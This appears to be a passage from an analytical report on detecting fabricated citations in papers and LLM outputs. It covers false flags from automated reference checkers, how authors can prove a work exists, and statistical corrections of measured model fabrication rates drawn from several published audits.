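A single unmatched title was therefore weak evidence against a paper, but several were strong evidence. Papers with more candidates have more chances of containing a hallucination, but that explains only part of the increase. If each candidate had an independent 5.5% chance of being hallucinated, a paper with five would have a 24% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Seven of the nine papers with exactly five candidates contained at least one. İlter found similar clustering, with two papers containing 11 of the 13 fabricated references.

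The researchers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and describe their total as a lower bound, because they may have missed some hallucinations. But they report no separate check for real works among the citations they called hallucinated, and any such works would make the total too high. There are probably few, because arXiv and the ACL's online archive keep full public lists of the papers they hold. The same procedure would be much more likely to mislabel real works in a bibliography full of theses and local journals.

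In *Phantom References*, Russinovich and colleagues count a reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist or its author list differs substantially from the record. They ignore differences in year and venue, minor name variants, and differences between citing the preprint and the published version. An invented author list is therefore enough by itself, whereas *HalluCitation Matters* requires a second mismatch. But a reference to a real paper with the wrong venue and page numbers could count as hallucinated in *HalluCitation Matters* and pass in *Phantom References*.

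Russinovich and colleagues call the references that still fail after RefChecker's web search "likely hallucinated", and their abstract describes no manual check for real works among them. A second search does little to protect real works that are hard to find online. Badalova and Mayr, who tested RefChecker and other tools, list incomplete metadata and database gaps among the tools' weaknesses.

Naddaf and Quill describe how Nature's news team checked the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The team followed each flagged citation's link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked in the cited journal's archives. In 65 publications, at least one reference did not seem to point to a real work. In 22, the references were genuine. The team could not tell in the other 13, in some cases because the cited articles were supposedly in regional journals in other languages.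 A conference that can only accept or reject papers would have to decide those 13 cases without enough evidence.

*Testing Our Foundations* requires positive evidence that a reference was fabricated, and it confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates. Most of the 30 had more than one suspicious feature. One gave the title of a real conference paper, but every listed author was wrong, and no paper in the proceedings started on the cited page.

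### The case for strict screening, and its limits

The main argument for strictness is that a fabricated reference casts doubt on the rest of the paper. Stringhini and Blackburn, who had screened submissions as chairs of two conferences, make this argument in *Is This the Real Life?* (2026). They add that letting authors replace a fabricated reference isn't enough, because the claim it was supposed to support stays in the paper, and other researchers may repeat that claim if the paper is published. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post responding to the NeurIPS board's more lenient view, compares hallucinated references to hallucinated experimental results and argues that their number doesn't matter.

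*HalluCitation Matters* argues against immediate penalties because authors may copy a bad reference in good faith. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper, and at least one paper cited it. In another case, a wrong arXiv number had spread to hundreds of citations. The study recommends asking for corrections when a paper has only a few bad references, and giving authors tools to check references before they submit.

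The two sides disagree about how much to infer from one bad reference. An author who copies an entry from Google Scholar without opening the work has been careless, but may still have run the experiments properly. The strict view is more convincing when there are several fabrications, when a key claim depends on one, or when the paper is a literature review, where the cited works are the evidence. Naddaf and Quill cite a proposal by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini to treat references to nonexistent works as research misconduct when they serve as data that directly support a study's conclusions.

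But even the strict arguments apply only to fabricated references, so they don't justify penalising an author whose reference a committee could not find. Stringhini and Blackburn themselves checked each flag by hand in Google Scholar, and each of the eight papers they rejected from one conference contained several fabricated references.

The committee can still reasonably ask the author for proof, because one copy of a work settles whether it exists, but it should ask before imposing a penalty. An author who has read a work can usually say where they found it, so failing to produce it after a fair chance is much stronger evidence that it doesn't exist than an empty search. If authors can respond only by appealing a rejection, an honest author may win the appeal but miss the conference.

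### Which authors are most exposed

There is good evidence about which references attract wrong flags. Stringhini and Blackburn ran their program, Hallucinator, on 50 NeurIPS papers known to contain hallucinated references. It flagged 172 references, of which 107 were hallucinated and 65 (38%) were wrong flags:

| Cause of the wrong flag | References |
|---|---|
| Work missing from every source searched, such as an old paper or a dataset | 10 |
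| Errors in reading the PDF or matching the text | 32 |
| Different author lists, as with book chapters and company reports | 23 |

They also warn that databases omit some publishers entirely in fields such as law and the social sciences. Tay's test suggests that missing DOIs are another cause. He ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, which marked seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real works, and the three worst cases from one of the tools had no DOI.

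Historians, lawyers, and researchers who cite work in other languages probably face more wrong flags, especially if their bibliographies are long. But none of the conferences or publishers discussed here has published its flags or rejections by country, language or field. Human checks may remove most of the difference, or checkers may be less thorough with languages they cannot read.

*HalluCitation Matters* found a relatively high rate of papers with hallucinated references in research on "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text. Many of these references were probably fabricated rather than real but obscure, since the study selected citations that seemed to point to arXiv or ACL papers, and the rate was also high in research on making language models more efficient, where most references are easy to find.

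arXiv may expose a different group of authors, because it uses an algorithm that detects AI-generated text to decide which papers need scrutiny. Dietterich acknowledged that both this process and the moderators could be biased. People who use a chatbot to improve their English might therefore attract more attention, though arXiv has released no figures that would show this. Co-authors are also exposed to penalties for references they never handled, since both arXiv and EMNLP can penalise everyone listed on a paper.

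None of the accounts above identifies an author who lost a paper over a real reference. This absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because ICLR and arXiv have not reported how many appeals they received or upheld. The closest documented cases come from Springer Nature, whose research-integrity director told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had shown how a problem arose, for example through a translation tool. If they could also show that the rest of the paper was reliable, the publisher corrected it.

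### What an author can supply as proof

The best proof depends on why the search failed:

| Problem | Useful proof |
|---|---|
| The author translated the title | The original title and a publisher's or library's record of it |
| The journal is not in the databases | The table of contents of the cited issue, and the article's first page |
| The work is a thesis | Its page in the university's repository, or a library shelf mark |
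| The book or report exists only in print | A library record, with scans of the title page and the cited page |
| The web page has gone offline | An archived copy |
| The details are wrong but the work is real | The correct reference, and the database entry that contained the error |

A DOI or an ISBN (the standard number for a book) is the quickest proof when the work has one, but the checker has to confirm that it leads to the same work. A scan can help when there is no online record, though a title page is easy to forge with image software. A library record is stronger evidence because the checker can ask the library to confirm that it holds the work. For a document held in a single archive, the author can supply the shelf mark and the archivist's contact details.

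When a citation lists invented authors for a real work, the citing author has to show both that the work exists and where the wrong names came from. A saved export from Google Scholar or an earlier draft can show the source of the names.

Authors can prevent some of these disputes by putting the evidence in the bibliography. They can give a translated title beside the original, and add a repository link or shelf mark for a thesis or archival report. A program may still flag the reference, but the person who reviews the flag will know where to look.

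## How missed works distort measured fabrication rates

A model's measured fabrication rate is the share of its references that a checker flags, so every real work the search misses raises the rate. If the search missed the same fraction of real works for every model, the measured rates would all be too high, but the ranking of models would still be correct. However, some models cite works that are much harder to find, which inflates their rates more.

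### Two models that fabricate equally often

Suppose that two models each fabricate 10% of their references. The first cites famous papers, and the search misses 2% of its real references. The second cites theses and local journals, and the search misses 20%. For 1,000 references from each model, a check that catches every fabrication gives these results:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
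| Fabricated references flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Real works flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Measured fabrication rate | 11.8% | 28.0% |

The second model seems to fabricate more than twice as often as the first. If it actually fabricated only 5% of its references, half the first model's rate, its measured rate would still be 24%.

As before, let b be the true share of fabricated references. The check flags all of these, plus a fraction of the real works equal to the miss rate, so

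measured rate = b + (1 − b) × miss rate

Solving for b gives the correction:

b = (measured rate − miss rate) / (1 − miss rate)

For the first model this is (0.118 − 0.02)/0.98, and for the second it is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80. Both come to 0.10.

Missed works distort the measured fabrication rate most for models that rarely fabricate. If a model fabricates half its references, a search that misses 2% of real works raises the measured rate only from 50% to 51%. If the model fabricates 1%, the same miss rate raises the measured rate to about 3%, and two-thirds of the flagged references are real. On average, the measured rate will be at least as high as the miss rate, however rarely the model fabricates.

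### What the correction needs

The correction assumes that fabricated references never get false hits. If a fabricated reference passes the check with probability f, the formula becomes

b = (measured rate − miss rate) / (1 − miss rate − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it as above, by writing the measured rate as a mixture of correct and wrong verdicts and solving for the true rate.

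A correction that ignores f, the share of problem references a tool accepts, can make the estimated rate less accurate. In the version of Badalova and Mayr's test with 71 real references and 33 problem ones, HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 of the real references and 18 of the problem ones. It flagged 37% of the list, close to the true 32%, but only because the 20 real references it wrongly flagged nearly offset the 15 problem references it missed. Correcting only for the wrongly flagged references would lower the estimate to 12%. Correcting for the missed ones as well (f = 15/33) brings it back to 32%.

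The correction also needs a good estimate of the miss rate. Suppose a researcher searches for 100 works known to be real and the search misses 20. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 13% to 29%, so the corrected fabrication rate for the second model in the example could be anywhere from zero to 17%.

The 100 works also have to resemble the ones the model cites. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns against estimating error rates once and using them for every model. If a researcher applied the average miss rate of 11% to both models in the example, the corrected fabrication rates would be 0.9% and 19.1%. The gap would grow from 16.2 to 18.2 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and divides both by the same number, which is less than 1, so it widens the gap and can't fix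 a wrong ranking.

Fiedler found this problem when language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models confidently put the wrong one ahead.

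An alternative is to check a random sample of each model's references by hand. Suppose 9% of the sample are fabricated, while the program flags 26% of the sample and 28% of all the model's references. The simplest version adds the two-point difference to the 9% and estimates a rate of 11%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version performed much better than the shared correction. But the people checking the sample have to find the works that the program misses, or they will repeat its errors.

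### Less famous court cases

Models can realistically differ a lot in how easy their references are to find. Liu and colleagues asked eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations. The GPT-3.5 models cited mostly landmark cases, and the median case they cited had itself been cited more than 500 times. For the GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105.

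Liu and colleagues checked every citation in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the cited volume and page. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Westlaw holds many decisions that free collections lack, so missed cases probably had little effect on these rates. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and still had the lowest rates.

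A study that used only CourtListener might have found a much smaller improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues found nothing there for about 10% of the citations in older briefs written by people. Suppose CourtListener also lacked 10% of the real cases that the best GPT-4o model cited, but only 2% of the more famous real cases that GPT-3.5 cited. The measured fabrication rates would have been about 11% and 26.5%, so a twentyfold improvement would have looked less than 2.5-fold. Models may use fewer Westlaw numbers than lawyers do, so the real effect could be smaller. But Liu and colleagues do say that the niche cases newer models cite are more likely to be missing from public collections.

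### Most of the "hallucinated" references may be real

The errors in Naser's March 2026 audit of ten models differed greatly between models, mainly because of how the program matched references to records. It gave each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year. A score of 80 or more counted as a "confirmed" match, and a score from 65 to 79 counted as a "probable" one. The headline rates treat everything below 80 as hallucinated, including the probable matches.

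The title score depends on the share of words two titles have in common. If a reference omits a subtitle that makes up half the full title, it gets 30 points for the title. Even with the right authors and year, its total score is only 70, so it counts as hallucinated in the headline rate.

GPT-4.1-mini rechecked 75 references from each group on the web. It judged all the confirmed matches to be real, along with 71 of the probable matches and 10.7% of the flagged references, which had all scored below 65 (95% interval about 5% to 20%). But probable matches made up 58% of the references counted as hallucinated in the headline rates. If the recheck is right, about 60% of all the references counted as hallucinated cited real works, and the overall rate would fall from 41.7% to about 17%.

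The effect varies widely between models:

| Model | Headline rate | Rate if probable matches count as real | Estimated share of real works missed in the headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% | 3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 45% |

The last column is rough because it applies the recheck's overall results to each model, the kind of shortcut Fiedler warns about. But the ranking changes even without that column. GPT-5-nano beats Llama 4 Maverick by ten points in the headline rates but loses by six when probable matches count as real. In the published figures, GPT-5-nano falls from second place to fifth, although Naser writes that the three best models stay the same whichever threshold is used.

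Many of the probable matches may be real works whose details the model got wrong. The headline rates could be defended if they are meant to include such errors, but not as rates of references to works that don't exist.

The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. Naser measured a fabrication rate of 26.6% for language technology and AI, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes the difference to models having seen less of the engineering literature, which appears mostly in subscription journals and leaves fewer traces online. But this may also make real engineering works harder for a checker to confirm. Models also had a higher measured rate when asked for recent works (74.1%) than for foundational ones (55.0%), and some of that gap could come from databases that had not yet added the newest papers.

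### What the second search can miss

The miss rate is the number of real works wrongly flagged divided by the total number of real works cited. If probable matches count as real, 12,089 references remain flagged, and 10.7% of them, about 1,290, would be real. The models cited roughly 58,000 real works, so the miss rate would be about 2%.

This estimate counts only the real works that the second search found. If GPT-4.1-mini recognised only half of the real works in its sample of 75, the sample contained 16 real works, and 21% of the flags were wrong. That is quite possible, because the databases had already found the works that were easy to find, and the rest were probably more obscure than average. The estimate could also be too high, because the model may have accepted a nonexistent work after finding a page that cites it.

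Researchers could measure how often the second search misses real works by adding dissertations from a library's shelves to the sample, without telling the model which ones they are, and counting how many it fails to confirm.

### Subtracting the errors of earlier years

Zhao and colleagues estimated fabrication without knowing the miss rate. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedical articles). A title search in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex found no match for 4.9% of the references.

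Manual checks showed that most of the wrong flags came from non-academic sources or badly parsed titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini remove references that did not seem to cite academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search cut it to 1.54%. Together, the two steps removed more than two-thirds of the original flags.

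The cleaning also narrowed what the audit could detect. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues report excluding references without a title, which made up 18.2% of the total. They also instructed GPT-4o-mini to class theses, dissertations and government reports as non-academic. The audit therefore should not count a real but unindexed thesis as a fabrication, but it also can't detect an invented one.

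Next, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar, where they also accepted some works known only from citations. They then estimated how far each month's share of unmatched references had risen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, holding the mix of cited journals constant, rather than treating all unmatched references as fabricated.

The reasoning is simple. Before ChatGPT, nearly all unmatched references were real works that the search had missed, so the unmatched share was the miss rate. If the miss rate has not changed since, the increase is

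b + (1 − b) × miss rate − miss rate = b × (1 − miss rate)

When the miss rate is small, this is almost exactly b. For August 2025, the last month in the data, the method gives these estimates:

| Collection | Share of references fabricated | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

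Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 by fitting a growth curve to the monthly counts and projecting the rest of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they sampled 10% of papers.

The subtraction removes any error that stays constant, such as a journal that no database has ever covered or a reference style that the parser always gets wrong. It fails when the miss rate changes, because it then counts the whole change as fabrication. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the miss rate in all four collections would account for about a third of the August estimate.

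The miss rate, the share of real works that a search fails to find, could change over time for several reasons. Databases take time to add new papers, so a search made in late 2025 would miss more of the works cited in a paper from that summer than of those cited in a 2022 paper. Coverage of a particular journal can also get worse, as happened with many Chinese journals in OpenAlex, and holding the mix of journals constant doesn't correct for this. Authors who use chatbots to find literature may also cite different real works than they did before. If these works are more famous, the miss rate falls and the method underestimates fabrication.

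Zhao and colleagues found real works from non-English journals among the unmatched references in PubMed Central, so they excluded any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This also removes references to invented journals, which lowers the estimate. SSRN had recently taken in many papers from outside the social sciences, so they also checked social science papers alone and still found the rise.

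They also had eight students search the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share the students judged to be hallucinated agreed with the method's prediction, within sampling error. This check is more useful than a second search usually is, because if many unmatched references from both before and after ChatGPT had been real works that nobody could find online, the students would have called them hallucinated and their share would have been higher than the prediction. But if such works had become more common since 2022, both figures would be too high and would still agree.

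Most of the increase is probably fabrication, because it became steep in mid-2024, while indexing delays should mainly affect the last few months. The increase is also larger in arXiv subfields where authors seem to use language models more. The total of 146,932 is much less certain, because it is sensitive to small changes in the miss rate and relies on four months of projected data.

### Two biomedical studies

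Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in the whole period, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many for August 2025 alone.

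The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit required more than a failed search to call a reference fabricated. It covered only the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. It first compared each reference with the record behind that identifier and, if the two did not match, looked for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted the reference as fabricated only if none of the four had the title, and otherwise recorded an error in the reference.

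A real work that no database lists will usually pass this test, because it either has no identifier or has one that leads to the right record. It can still fail if its reference was given the wrong identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspected that publishers' software often causes this error by matching references to the wrong papers.

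The test also misses fabricated references that have no identifier. The audit left out about 28.5 million references, or 23%, because they had none. If these included nearly all the fabrications that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, about 1.2% of the excluded references would be fabricated. That is plausible, so the two audits don't necessarily contradict each other. But many real works that databases miss also lack identifiers, and they may account for some of the difference between the two estimates.

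The audit reported a precision of 91%, so about 360 of its 4,046 flags were wrong. Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that the audit caught. The audit found that fabricated references rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, and wrong flags are unlikely to explain this growth. If the 360 were spread evenly over the papers, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 to each year's rate. Removing them would make the increase roughly twentyfold instead of thirteenfold.

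In a later study, the same group treated a failed search as sufficient evidence of fabrication. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They searched for each title in the same four databases, reviewed close matches by hand, and called the reference fabricated if no title matched. By this definition, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses were fabricated.

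Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that a real but unindexed work could end up in this group. They argue that their search can catch such cases because it found 548 real works from outside biomedicine through OpenAlex. But those works were indexed, so they show why it helps to search OpenAlex as well as PubMed, and are no evidence that the search can catch works missing from all four databases. In another check, they accepted only PubMed numbers as identifiers. The fabrication rate did not change, and could not have, because it depends only on the title search.

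The miss rate is probably low, since biomedical journals are well indexed, but even a low rate would distort some models' results much more than others'. If it were 5%, correcting for it would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's fabrication rate from 13.0% to 8.4%, a drop of more than a third, but would barely change the 98.4% rate for Ministral 3B, the worst model.

Refusals also affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest measured rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Among the references it did give, 21.3% were unmatched. The correction should start from 21.3%, because a search can't miss a work that the model never cited. If the search misses 5% of real works, the corrected rate is about 17%.
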